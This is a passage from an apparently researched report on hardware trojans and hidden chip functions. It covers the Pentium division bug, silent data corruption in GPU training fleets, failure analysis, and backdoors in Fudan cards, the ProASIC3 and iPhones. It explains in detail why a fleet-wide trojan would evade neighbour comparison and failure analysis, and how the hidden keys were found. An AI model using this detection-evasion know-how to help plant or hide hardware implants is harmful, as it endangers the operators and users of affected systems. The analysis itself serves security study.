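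A warning to agencies would also be hard to keep secret. If 500 officials had to know, and each had a 0.1% chance of revealing it each year, as assumed in the earlier leak example, the chance of exposure would be 39% a year. Officials with security clearances may be more discreet, but replacing thousands of accelerators would also attract attention.

The government would have good reasons to tell the maker about the trojan. Private companies own most of the accelerators, and the government may want to protect their AI models from a foreign state. It may also need the maker's design file to confirm the finding. But a warning could reveal the laboratory's methods or, if the tip came from a spy, endanger the source. Publishing the details could also help other attackers before the owners could block the trojan.

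A government that worked out the trigger might use the trojan against a rival that uses the same accelerators. Each use would risk exposing the trojan, and the original attacker could not control that risk.

Existing reporting rules would probably not force anyone to disclose a trojan. Since 2019, federal contractors have had to report counterfeit and suspected counterfeit parts to a database shared by government and industry, according to Blessing. But a genuine chip with a trojan is not a counterfeit in the ordinary sense, and the rule applies only to contractors. In the disputed case of the ProASIC3, a chip with military uses, academics went public.

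Outsiders may never learn what a government knows. Reimann and colleagues mention an unconfirmed story that hardware trojans kept a Syrian radar from warning of an airstrike more than ten years ago. A rival state has more to gain from publicity, especially if the chip comes from an opponent's leading company. It can also make the accusation without proof. When China publicly questioned Nvidia about alleged hidden functions in the H20, it published no technical evidence.

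## Faults found in use: the Pentium division bug, data-center errors and returned chips

People sometimes discover a bad chip from its wrong answers, without opening it. For more than a year, every Pentium processor that Intel sold had the same flaw in its division circuit, and a mathematician found it from the results alone. Data-center operators now routinely look for wrong answers and have caught many faulty processors. But they mostly compare chips of the same model, which can't expose a change that every unit shares.

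### How Nicely found the flaw

Intel shipped the first Pentiums on March 22, 1993. A year later Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, added one to the computers he was using to count prime numbers. He was also adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two.

*Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes a search that took months. On June 13, 1994, Nicely's count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published value. He spent the summer looking for a mistake in some 3,000 lines of code, found a bug in his compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), and for a while thought it explained the discrepancy. But on October 4, after he had rewritten the code, the Pentium's sum of reciprocals differed from that of an older Intel 486 by far more than rounding could explain. He repeatedly halved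 the range until he had traced the error to one number, 824,633,702,441, whose reciprocal the Pentium calculated incorrectly.

He still had to rule out other causes. A second Pentium, with a different make of motherboard, gave the same wrong reciprocal. A spreadsheet and a program in another language gave it too, so the compiler was not the cause. The error went away when he switched off the Pentium's floating-point unit, the part that does arithmetic with fractions. On October 22 he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office supply store, and it also gave the wrong answer.

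Nicely needed the 486 to find the error, because if all his computers had been Pentiums, they would have given the same wrong reciprocal. His program also calculated every reciprocal to many more decimal places with integer arithmetic, but this check didn't reveal the error. The integer code used the floating-point unit in a few places, so its results were slightly wrong too, and the two sums differed by less than the rounding error he expected.

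Intel's engineers had already found the flaw in May or June, apparently while testing a similar unit for the next processor, and the company had corrected the design without warning customers. Nicely phoned Intel on October 24. After six days without an explanation, he emailed about a dozen people and magazines likely to have access to other Pentiums. A trade paper published the story on November 7, CNN reported it two weeks later, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on December 12. About a week after that, Intel offered to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million.

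The flaw had stayed hidden from Intel for about 14 months and from the public for about 19, but the recall came only seven weeks after Nicely's email. One reason is that anyone with a Pentium could check the claim. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives 1.33382 on a good chip and 1.33374 on a flawed one. If someone published the trigger of a fleet-wide trojan, owners worldwide could confirm it just as easily.

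### One error in nine billion divisions

Intel estimated that the Pentium division bug affected about one in 8.77 billion random divisions. If N chips each do r divisions a year, and each division has a probability p of going wrong, the expected number of errors per year is N × r × p.

| Chips | Divisions by each chip | Expected errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 a day | 0.00004 |
| 1 million | 900 a day | 37 |
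| 1 | 1 million a second | 3,600 |

The first row roughly represents Intel's typical user, whom the company expected to encounter an error once in 27,000 years. At that rate, a million users would together encounter 37 errors a year. A single chip that did nothing but divide would produce about a hundred times as many errors as those million users combined, which helps explain why the person who noticed the bug was a number theorist.

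IBM, which sold a competing processor, argued that the numbers in spreadsheets are much more likely than random ones to trigger the flaw. It calculated that 100,000 customers each doing 15 minutes of calculations a day would together get 4,000 errors a day. At that rate, a million customers would get about 15 million errors a year. Nicely considered Intel's estimate more realistic.

By either estimate, almost everyone who encountered an error overlooked it. Nicely says roughly a million people had used Pentiums, over more than a year, and none of them had noticed. If those users encountered 37 errors and noticed none, the chance of noticing any one error was probably below 8%. On IBM's figures, it was below one in five million. The errors were usually in the ninth or tenth digit, according to Ken Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). Nicely's workplace later left two flawed Pentiums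 in public use and offered a reward to anyone who ran into the error in ordinary work, but nobody claimed it in five years.

The engineer Tim Coe diagnosed the Pentium's division bug without opening a chip. He deduced how the Pentium divides, and which entries in a lookup table must be faulty, from a list of reciprocals it got wrong. Thirty years later Shirriff photographed the table on the die and reconstructed its contents from the pattern of transistors. He found 16 missing entries, five of which cause errors. Shirriff knew where to look, though, and the table is large enough to see with the naked eye.

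The flaw was also in Intel's own design, so comparing the die with the design file would not have revealed it.

### Processors that miscalculate in data centers

A chip can also compute wrongly because of a defect in that one unit. When the wrong result raises no error signal, engineers call it silent data corruption.

Google found the problem after a harmless code change made its servers use certain instructions more often. Some results came out wrong, and engineers traced them to a small number of machines, according to the paper summary *#18 Cores that don't count* (2021). The processor cores responsible otherwise seemed fine. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few such cores per several thousand machines.

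At Meta, a processor calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of about 156, and rows went missing from a database. Meta then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives the company's rate as about one in 1,000 machines, which fits those counts.

Meta runs long tests when a machine is already out of service, for instance during maintenance, and very short tests alongside the machine's normal work. According to Meta (2022), the short tests can find 70% of the faults within 15 days, while the long tests may need about six months to find the same ones. But only the long tests find the remaining 30%.

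Tests like these compare results with known correct answers, so they could in principle catch a fleet-wide trojan, but only if they happened to trigger it.

### Accelerators in large training runs

Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes six of them to silent data corruption, or one for every 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google has estimated that silent data corruption occurred once every week or two while it trained its Gemini models on TPUs.

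Those figures include only the corruption that somebody noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built to catch the rest. In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure.

If the 4.3 million H100s and H200s ran all year and had incidents at ByteDance's rate, they would have about 19,000 a year, and an error caused by a trojan would add one to that total.

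The ByteDance system uses two kinds of check. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and calculates them again later, so the system stores a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. This accounted for 12 of the 18 incidents. The other check uses a rule of arithmetic. If A and B are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

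The left side adds up each row of the product matrix, and the right side computes the same sums with a much shorter calculation. If the two differ by more than rounding allows, the system repeats the suspicious part of the multiplication when the GPU is idle and checks whether the result changes.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes another ByteDance system, which starts from a symptom such as a sudden jump in the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. The system splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares their intermediate results. If the results differ, comparing them with those from a third group of machines can show which half is wrong. The system then repeats the calculation in more detail until it finds the first wrong number and the GPU that produced it. It has identified 40 defective GPUs.

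Meta does something similar within a single server, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). All the GPUs in the server perform the same calculation, and if one GPU's result differs from all the others, Meta treats that GPU as faulty. Meta also runs this check before a server goes into use, and finds more than twice as many of these faults as it does with the vendor's own tool.

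Routine monitoring would have missed most of these GPUs. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 of them and found nothing unusual in their temperatures, clock speeds or memory-error counts. Only a quarter had shown the fault before deployment, and 40% first showed it after about a year. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight faulty machines and caught two. These machines were a hard test for the diagnostics because all eight had passed stress tests before ByteDance deployed them.

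Monitoring a model's training progress is not a much better way to catch these errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated permanent GPU faults and found that only about 1% of silent corruptions produced an infinity or an invalid number, the easiest errors to spot. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption, and found that the faults could push a model's parameters off course while its loss looked normal. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first moved by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

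### When every unit has the same fault

A defective GPU stands out because its neighbors give the right answer. If every unit has the same trojan and receives the same data, they all give the same wrong answer, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the fault. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can't settle a case in which every group of machines produces the same corrupted result. They would then use known good machines and the vendor's diagnostics, but if the trojan is fleet-wide, no machine with that model of GPU is good.

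Calculating something twice on one GPU has the same weakness, unless the trojan behaves differently the second time. The row-sum check is more promising because it compares the result with a rule of arithmetic instead of another GPU. A trojan that altered a product but not the sums would fail this check. But the system confirms an alarm by repeating the calculation, so if it got the same wrong number again, it would presumably treat the alarm as false. An operator worried about trojans could keep a record of those alarms and repeat the calculations on a different kind of chip.

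The system also issues a warning when one GPU's row sums are off by far more than is normal for the others. ByteDance had 21 of these warnings and attributed 11 to faulty GPUs. Another six came from a single GPU whose fault the existing tests could not reproduce. A GPU like that is probably defective, but a trojan that acted occasionally in one machine could look much the same.

Replacing hardware might provide another clue. ByteDance found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as it removed the bad GPUs. Errors from a fleet-wide trojan would continue, because the replacements would have it too. Most engineers would then blame the software. They would usually be right, since Nicely put the odds at between a thousand and a million to one that a wrong result on a Pentium came from software rather than the chip.

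To expose the trojan, somebody needs a reference that doesn't share it. Another chip model can provide one, as the 486 did for Nicely. Meta has trained tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and the losses agreed to within 0.3%. This is good evidence against a trojan that badly damages training on one of them, but weak evidence against one that makes small or rare changes. Nicely's results should have agreed to many decimal places, but accelerators work with far fewer digits and add numbers in different orders, so results from two healthy chip models seldom match bit for bit. Zheng and colleagues found that changing only the network layout can noticeably change the loss.

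An operator could instead recalculate a sample of operations in software on an ordinary processor, at higher precision, and look for differences too large to be rounding errors. This would work well against frequent errors. But if the operator checked one operation in a million and the trojan corrupted only 100 in total, the chance of catching any would be about 0.01%. Checking every operation would cost far more than the training.

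No reference calculation is needed when a chip produces something it plainly never should. For example, a message to an unknown address is suspicious even if every accelerator in the building sends one.

If a selective trojan causes errors, neighbor comparison works as usual, and the operator removes the altered units as defective.

### What happens to a returned accelerator

An operator that finds a faulty accelerator can return it to the maker, often with a good idea of where the fault is. Lei and colleagues noticed that one GPU's errors appeared at regular intervals in its output. Without opening the chip, they traced the errors to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit, number 94. The same inputs gave correct results on other circuits in that unit.

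The maker's failure analysts generally start with cheap, harmless methods and move on to slow, destructive ones.

| Step | What the analyst does | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Repeats the factory tests and X-rays the package for cracks and bad joints | The whole chip, but mostly its behavior and its connections |
| Fault location | Uses the built-in test circuits, and the heat or faint light that circuits give off, to narrow down the site | The whole die at first, in little detail |
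| Electrical probing | Reads signals with a laser through the back of the die, or touches fine needles to exposed contacts | A few suspect circuits |
| Delayering | Strips or slices the die at the fault and photographs it | Usually a tiny area |
| Comparison | Checks the images against the design file | The same tiny area |

In practice analysts consult the design file well before the last step, because they need it to find their way around the die.

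Makers do not appear to publish what share of returned accelerators goes through each step of failure analysis. For most, the analysis probably stops early. Some pass the factory tests again, and the analyst records that she found no fault. Others have a bad memory stack or solder joint, which she can identify without stripping the die. Even when the fault is in the logic, the maker has little reason to take apart another chip if it has already explained the same fault in earlier ones.

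When analysts do strip a die, they examine the fault site because the customer wants to know why the chip failed and nobody is paying for a survey of the rest. At the speed of the Bochum test on the 28 nm chip, imaging a 100-by-100-micrometer site would take about 22 minutes, compared with three and a half years for a whole H100.

Analysts also like to compare a failed chip with a working one of the same model. If a fleet-wide trojan gave off a little heat or light, it would do so in both chips, and the analyst would take it for part of the normal design unless she noticed that the design file shows nothing there.

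### From a dormant trojan to an active one

While a fleet-wide trojan is dormant, failure analysts would find it only if an unrelated fault lay next to it. The chance of this can be estimated, though the inputs are guesses. Suppose owners return 1% of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s each year, and analysts strip the logic die of one in a hundred of those. They would examine 430 sites a year, each covering about 1/81,000 of the die. If the faults were spread at random, the chance that any of the sites included the trojan would be about 0.5% a year. If an analyst whose image included the trojan recognized it half the time, the discovery rate would be about 0.003 a year, or a 1.3% chance over five years.

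Real faults cluster in certain parts of the die, possibly in the most heavily used circuits. If so, a trojan in a rarely used circuit would be even less likely to be found. Examining the same weak spot in hundreds of chips also covers very little more of the die than examining it in one.

#### Wrong results

If a pattern in the data triggers the trojan, any chip of the same model that receives that data will make the same error. Comparing a chip with its neighbors will then suggest that the hardware is fine, and engineers will look for a bug in the code until somebody tries a different model of chip.

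If the attacker activates the trojan in only one machine, that GPU's results will differ from those of its neighbors, and the operator is likely to notice. The fault can then lead an analyst to the right circuits, which never happens with a dormant trojan, but she can trace it only if it recurs. Operators are used to ordinary defects that come and go. One of ByteDance's GPUs, for example, passed every offline test after a reboot and failed again a month later. A trojan that stopped after doing its work could also be recorded as "no fault found."

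Suppose the attacker's activity caused ten such single-machine errors a year, operators traced half of them to a GPU and returned it, analysts stripped the right part of the die in 5% of those cases, and they recognized the trojan half the time. The discovery rate would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.125 a year, and the chance of discovery over five years would be 46% instead of 1.3%. All four inputs are guesses, but even more cautious ones would probably raise the rate a good deal.

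#### Power and traffic

A trojan that steals data needn't cause wrong results. It would use some extra power, but probably too little to notice. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta runs AMD's MI350X with a power limit of 1,000 watts. A trojan that drew a tenth of a watt would add 0.01%, much less than the variation between healthy chips of the same model. If every unit drew the extra power all the time, operators would take it for the chip's normal consumption.

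Unusual traffic is a better clue. Equipment outside the accelerator can record it, so the trojan cannot easily hide it, and the operator needs only a list of approved destinations to spot it. But it is hard to trace to the silicon. Engineers would first suspect an intruder, malicious software or the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip). They would have little reason to suspect the circuits until they saw the traffic continue on a machine with clean software, and many would replace the server long before that.

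## Hidden access functions: Fudan cards, a military-grade chip and the iPhone

In at least one case, unusual network traffic did lead investigators to a hidden function in a chip, which spies were using to take over iPhones. Researchers found two more hidden functions, in a contactless card and in a chip with military customers, by sending commands to the chips and studying the responses. Like a fleet-wide trojan, each function seems to have been in every unit of the affected models. The three functions stayed out of public view for four to 26 years. But all three appear to have been part of the original designs, and there is no evidence that a foundry added any of them.

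### The Fudan card chip

Hotels, offices and transit systems use MIFARE Classic cards as keys and tickets. Philips, whose chip business is now NXP Semiconductors, launched the cards in 1994, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Backdoor in Millions of RFID Cards Allows Instant Cloning*. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics makes compatible chips without a license. In 2020 it released the FM11RF08S, which added protection against every known attack that requires access to the card but not the reader.

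The card's memory has 16 sectors, each with two keys that the owner can set. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, showed that the chip also accepts another key, which was the same in every FM11RF08S he tested. This key opens every sector for reading, even where the owner's settings forbid it. Anyone who has it can also work out the owner's keys after a few minutes near the card. Recovering 32 different random keys from one card took about 17 minutes.

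SecurityWeek reports that millions of cards are affected, though no exact count appears to be public. Quarkslab (2024), the French security company where Philippe Teuwen works, found the chips in many hotels in the US, Europe and India. It thinks many buyers don't know that their MIFARE Classic cards contain a Fudan chip.

Quarkslab had its first samples in 2020. All existing attacks failed on them, but the company had other priorities and put them aside. Around 2022, as the cards became more common, hobbyists began to study them seriously. Teuwen then developed an attack that worked only if the owner had reused a key across sectors or cards.

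He wanted something more general, so he sent the card every possible value of a one-byte command and watched how it responded. It should have accepted two authentication commands, one for each of a sector's keys, but it responded to 16. Only eight of them worked with the owner's keys, which suggested that there was another key. His attack on reused keys would recover that key if it was the same in every sector, and two minutes later it had.

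#### The second key

Teuwen next tried the extra commands on the previous model, the FM11RF08, which Fudan was advertising by November 2007. They worked there too, but with a different key, which he recovered with an existing attack. This second key also opened old NXP and Infineon chips in his card collection.

The oldest of these chips with a firm date is an NXP chip from week 14 of 1998, so the second key had been in use for at least 26 years when Teuwen published it. An Infineon chip in a travel card from Tampere, Finland, could date from 1996, but he was not sure he was reading its production data correctly. In September 2024, Quarkslab reported a third key, specific to another Fudan chip.

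NXP seems to have dropped the second key long before outsiders knew about it. A chip from February 2001 accepts that key, but a newer model from June 2001 accepts the extra commands only with the owner's keys.

Plenty of capable people had examined these cards in the meantime. Teuwen cites 11 earlier works on their security, the first from 2007, and none of them appears to have reported the function. Trying 256 commands is easy, but researchers had already broken the card's encryption and could get in without looking for another way. The search became worthwhile when Fudan released a chip that resisted their attacks. (Somebody may have found the function earlier and kept quiet.)

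#### Was it malicious?

Nobody has publicly established who wanted the function or why. Teuwen calls it a backdoor and leaves open why three companies' chips share a key. One possible explanation is that Fudan copied the function along with the rest of the design. A Fudan patent application from 2001 appears to describe the card's secret protocol, seven years before researchers published it, so Fudan knew the design well.

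Copying can't fully explain the hidden access function in the FM11RF08S, because the chip has a new key. Somebody at Fudan presumably knew about the function, chose to keep it and changed the key. They could have kept it for factory testing or for covert access, and the chip's behavior fits both.

### The ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the customer configures after buying it. The American company Actel designed it in 2002 and released it in 2005, according to Decrypted Tech's *Microsemi Responds To Claims Of a Backdoor In Their FPGA Products*. Microsemi took over Actel in 2010.

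A customer's configuration may contain valuable designs or secret algorithms, so Actel promised that nobody could read it back out of the chip. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reported that someone with the right 128-bit key could read it through the chip's test port. The key also allowed them to access protected memory and reprogram the chip. The researchers found the same key in four Actel product families.

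They tested an industrial version of the chip. Sergei Skorobogatov, of the University of Cambridge, says the military version uses the same die and differs in how the company tests it. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov (2012) wrote that an attacker could target "potentially millions of systems". That is not a count of chips, and it comes from a letter that included a request for more funding.

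#### How the researchers found it

Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods, of the company Quo Vadis Labs, learned many of the test port's commands from Actel's development software, then scanned the port for others. Some commands led to storage locations that they could not find in any documentation, and some of those locations could not be overwritten.

One of the unknown commands required a key. The researchers found it by measuring tiny changes in the chip's power consumption as it checked their guesses. They estimated that standard equipment would have needed about 2,000 years, but a more sensitive device from Woods's company took about a day. The whole scan took two weeks and left the chip intact.

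The function had been on the market for about seven years when the public heard of it, but some officials probably knew earlier. According to Skorobogatov's log of the work, *Research project* (University of Cambridge, 2012), he and his sponsor briefed a government department in August 2011. He describes finding backdoors as one of the project's most striking results. Officials soon asked the researchers not to publish until other departments had discussed the possible impact. The first public report came in May 2012, at least nine months after the briefing, when somebody posted a link to early drafts of the paper on Reddit. The paper had been due to appear that September.

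#### Backdoor or test facility?

Microsemi replied on May 31, 2012 that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). The company said it could not confirm or deny the findings without the researchers' technical details and equipment.

Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) quotes more of Microsemi's reply. Microsemi said the key led to an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which was disabled in all shipped chips. It said nobody could enter the facility on a customer-programmed chip without the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that the passcode protected the facility only if the customer set a special fuse, which Microsemi did not tell customers about, and that they could also extract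 the passcode.

Robert Graham, a security researcher, argued in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) that the function was probably a debugging feature. Designers often buy the test port as a ready-made block, and changing a finished chip to remove it is expensive, so they may instead lock the dangerous commands with a key. Graham wrote that this could be seen as either a security measure or a secret backdoor. But in a second post (Errata Security, 2012), he called Microsemi's reply dishonest because the company had ignored the fact that the researchers had read back a configuration that was supposed to be unreadable.

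Skorobogatov and Woods had anticipated the argument about debugging. They accepted that chips have undocumented test commands, but used the word "backdoor" only for commands that give access to a customer's protected data. They also found traces of the function in Actel's design software and concluded that it was a deliberate part of the chip's security system. According to Skorobogatov, Microsemi had confirmed to them by September 2012 that the function was the factory test interface.

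The two descriptions are compatible. There is strong evidence that Actel's designers knew about the function and that it did something the company had told customers was impossible. The evidence of a malicious purpose is weak, since a manufacturer has good reasons to want access to a chip's internal state.

Early news coverage blamed China, where the chip was said to have been made. The researchers denied accusing China and named Actel as the likely source. Graham also thought it highly improbable that a manufacturer had added something so complex. The traces in Actel's software support this view, because a foundry would have had no obvious way to put them there.

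The function remained in chips already in use after its discovery. Skorobogatov said only a new chip design could remove it. He and his colleagues developed protective measures for worried customers, but these only made an attack slower and more expensive.

### Operation Triangulation

In June 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky made public a spying campaign against iPhones called Operation Triangulation. Each attack began with an iMessage that infected the phone without any action by its owner. The attackers combined four flaws unknown to Apple, one of which involved a hidden hardware feature.

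Recent iPhones have hardware that protects sensitive parts of the operating system's memory, even from an attacker who can already write to the rest. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), three Kaspersky researchers, explained how attackers bypassed this protection. The attackers wrote data, its destination and a short check code to certain registers, which are small storage locations that control the hardware. The chip then put the data in the protected memory. Apple's software did not use these registers.

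The attack code supported five generations of iPhone chips, from the A12 to the A16, and Larin found the same feature in the M1 chip used in Macs. Apple does not publish how many phones it sells, but five generations must amount to hundreds of millions of phones. The first phones with the A12 went on sale in September 2018.

#### From network traffic to registers

Kaspersky's researchers found the feature by analyzing an attack that used it, not by inspecting the silicon. They noticed the attack while monitoring the Wi-Fi network that Kaspersky employees used for their mobile devices (Paganini, 2023, *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*). They then took the attack code apart and found that it wrote to hardware addresses they did not recognize.

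Larin found no mention of the addresses in Apple's hardware descriptions, published source code or firmware. But nearby addresses belonged to the coprocessor that manages the phone's graphics. When he tried to access the unknown registers, that coprocessor crashed, which confirmed that they were connected to it. He also monitored a large part of the same address range on an M1 Mac and saw no sign that macOS used it.

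The attack code therefore showed the researchers where the feature was and gave them a working example of how to use it. Without the code, they would have had little reason to look there. The circuit was probably for debugging, and an inspector studying the die might have noticed it and assumed that was its purpose.

By using the feature, the attackers also gave many people a chance to notice the attack. According to BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature*, Russian officials said that thousands of people in diplomatic missions and embassies might have had their phones infected. If the attackers had infected 2,000 phones, and each infection had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being noticed and investigated, the chance of exposure would have been 86%. An infection was surely much more likely to be noticed and investigated at a security company that monitored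 its own network.

#### Five years, and an innocent explanation

The Kaspersky team publicly described the feature on December 27, 2023, a little over five years after the first A12 phones came out. The attackers had known about it for at least part of that time, but the researchers could not work out how they had found out about it.

The feature was probably not malicious. Larin and colleagues first guessed that Apple or the factory had intended it for debugging or testing, or had included it by mistake. They thought the check code was simple protection against unauthorized use. In January 2024 they added that Hector Martin, a hardware hacker, had identified the check code as an error-correcting code, which detects and repairs damaged data. This makes it more likely that the feature was a tool for debugging the chip's cache, a small, fast memory, and less likely that a secret key protected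 it.

Even if the feature had an innocent origin, attackers exploited it. Russian officials blamed the US National Security Agency for the campaign without offering evidence, and Kaspersky said it could not attribute the attack to any known group.

Kaspersky told Apple about the feature, and Apple blocked it in iOS 16.6 by adding the registers to a list of addresses to which the operating system restricts access. The circuit is still in the phones, but the attackers can no longer use it this way on updated phones. Someone who uses a hidden hardware function can therefore lose access to it almost as quickly as to a software flaw, if the maker's software controls that access.

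### Comparing the hidden years

The table lists the second Fudan key separately because it is older and appears in other companies' chips. The years run from the first known chip to public disclosure.

| Function | Units | First known chip | Made public | Hidden for | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Fudan key | Probably millions | 2020 | 2024 | about 4 years | Trying every command |
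| Second key (Fudan, NXP, Infineon) | Unknown | 1998 or earlier | 2024 | at least 26 years | Follow-up to the first find |
| ProASIC3 test access | Unknown, perhaps millions | 2005 | 2012 | about 7 years | Scanning the test port |
| iPhone registers | Hundreds of millions | 2018 | 2023 | about 5 years | An attack on a security company |

Hidden functions were not obviously found sooner in chips made in larger numbers. The iPhone chips far outnumbered the new Fudan chips, yet their hidden feature went undiscovered slightly longer. Four functions are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the earlier calculation, in which more copies of a chip made discovery more likely only if they brought in more inspectors or gave the function more chances to malfunction.

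The researchers' motives seem to have mattered more. Teuwen investigated the new Fudan card because it resisted the usual attacks, and Skorobogatov and Woods chose the ProASIC3 because Actel advertised its security so strongly. Kaspersky's researchers were investigating an attack on their own colleagues.

The figures also overstate how long the functions were completely secret. The makers' engineers presumably knew about at least some of them. Officials had probably heard about the ProASIC3 function before the public did, and the Triangulation attackers were already using the iPhone registers.

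### Why the discovered cases mislead

The four functions stayed secret for about 10 years on average, but this is not an estimate for a typical hidden function, because the table includes only functions that somebody has found and published. A similar function that went on sale in 2005 and is still secret would already have lasted longer than three of the four, but nobody could add it to the table. The same selection effect applies to estimates of how long software flaws stay secret.

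A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose chipmakers had released hidden functions at a steady pace for the past 30 years, and every function had the same constant discovery rate. The last column shows what a researcher would calculate from the published cases.

| True average time to discovery | Share discovered so far | Average hidden time of the discovered functions |
|---|---|---|
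| 5 years | 83% | 4.0 years |
| 20 years | 48% | 7.8 years |
| 100 years | 14% | 9.5 years |

Making the true average 20 times as long only slightly more than doubles the observed average. The expected average in the last column cannot exceed 10 years, however slow discovery is, because a recently released function appears in the data only if somebody found it quickly. Four cases are far too few to distinguish a true average of 20 years from one of 100.

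Functions in a shared blind spot would make the estimate even worse. If half of all hidden functions were impossible to find, the share discovered would halve, but the last column would not change. The size of the blind spot therefore can't be estimated from the published cases.

The cases are also unrepresentative because two of the functions responded to commands an outsider could send, and attackers used the third against people who could analyze it. A trojan that gave no response until it received a long secret value would not have shown up in Teuwen's test of 256 commands. If its owner never used it, there would be no attack code to study. Such a trojan would be less likely to appear in a table like the one above, and would probably go undiscovered for longer than the functions listed there.

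Even within the MIFARE family, the number of hidden functions is unknown. Teuwen lists more than a dozen related chips that he would like tested for a known backdoor key or a new one. He also asks whether he missed a backdoor in the cards that accept only the owner's keys.

### Design features and foundry insertions

The evidence in all three cases suggests that the designers added the hidden functions. Fudan's new chip has a new key, and Actel's software contains traces of the test function. The iPhone feature appears in five successive generations of chips, so a foundry would have had to insert it into each new design without Apple noticing.

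If the functions were in the design files, a comparison like the Bochum team's would not have exposed them. How long they stayed hidden is therefore more relevant to a trojan from a designer or a supplier of circuit blocks than to one added by a foundry, which such a comparison could reveal.

Test functions are also normal in chips, so engineers who know about one have little reason to report it. The leak rate may be close to zero even if hundreds of people know about the function, whereas everyone in a foundry plot would know they were hiding something.

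Accelerators need test and debugging circuits too. If an outsider found an undocumented command in an accelerator, the maker could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was for factory testing. The dispute over the ProASIC3 suggests that it would be easier to prove the function existed than to prove why it was there.

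## Accusations without published proof: Supermicro servers and Nvidia's H20

The researchers who found hidden functions in the Fudan cards, the ProASIC3 and the iPhone explained their evidence in enough detail for others to check it. Two better-known accusations came without such evidence. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips on motherboards sold by Supermicro, an American server maker. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

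### Bloomberg's reports

*The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2018) reported that agents of the Chinese military had forced factories to add a tiny chip to Supermicro's server boards. It said the attack had reached almost 30 US companies, including Amazon and Apple, and that Amazon's security experts and Apple had both found the chip in 2015. Unnamed US officials said the chips let spies alter a server's operating system and control it remotely, according to Fortune (2018). The servers had reportedly also reached Defense Department data centers.

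The alleged implant was an extra part on a circuit board, not a silicon trojan. It would still have given whoever controlled it great power. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley, told The Verge (2018) that it amounted to a "god mode" attack on the subsystem that administrators use to manage a server. An extra part should be much easier to find than a few altered cells in a chip, because an inspector can compare the board with its parts list.

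In February 2021 the same reporters published a second article, *The Long Hack*, with three main claims:

- In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines up.
- In 2014 hackers got into Intel's network through malicious software from Supermicro's update site.
- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip on Supermicro boards.

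Only the last claim involves an implant like the one in the 2018 story. Some sources now spoke under their own names, including people who said officials had briefed them about the extra chip. But Bloomberg still did not show a board with one.

### The denials and the audit

Apple's head of information security wrote to Congress that the company had never found malicious chips in any server or contacted the FBI about such chips, The Verge (2018) reported. Apple also said it was under no gag order. It guessed that Bloomberg's sources had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. If so, people had retold a real but ordinary software problem as a hardware attack.

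Amazon said it had never found modified hardware in any of its data centers, and that Bloomberg had not seen the security report Amazon commissioned. The technology blogger Gruber (2018) quoted Amazon's reply and concluded that either Bloomberg was badly wrong about the two companies or the companies had issued blatantly false denials.

The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies, which they could have said without examining any servers. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, counted both agencies among those who denied the report, but their statements were weaker than denials.

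In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside audit of old and new motherboards had found no malicious hardware (iMore, *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?*, 2018). Reuters reported that the auditor, an investigations firm called Nardello & Co., had tested samples of current boards and of the versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and had checked design files and software. Supermicro commissioned the audit, and the number of boards tested does not appear to be public.

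Bloomberg stood by the 2018 story, and Supermicro dismissed the 2021 article as a mishmash of inaccurate allegations. Neither side has given outsiders enough evidence to settle the matter. Bloomberg has not produced an implant, and an audit of a sample of boards can't show that the rest had none.

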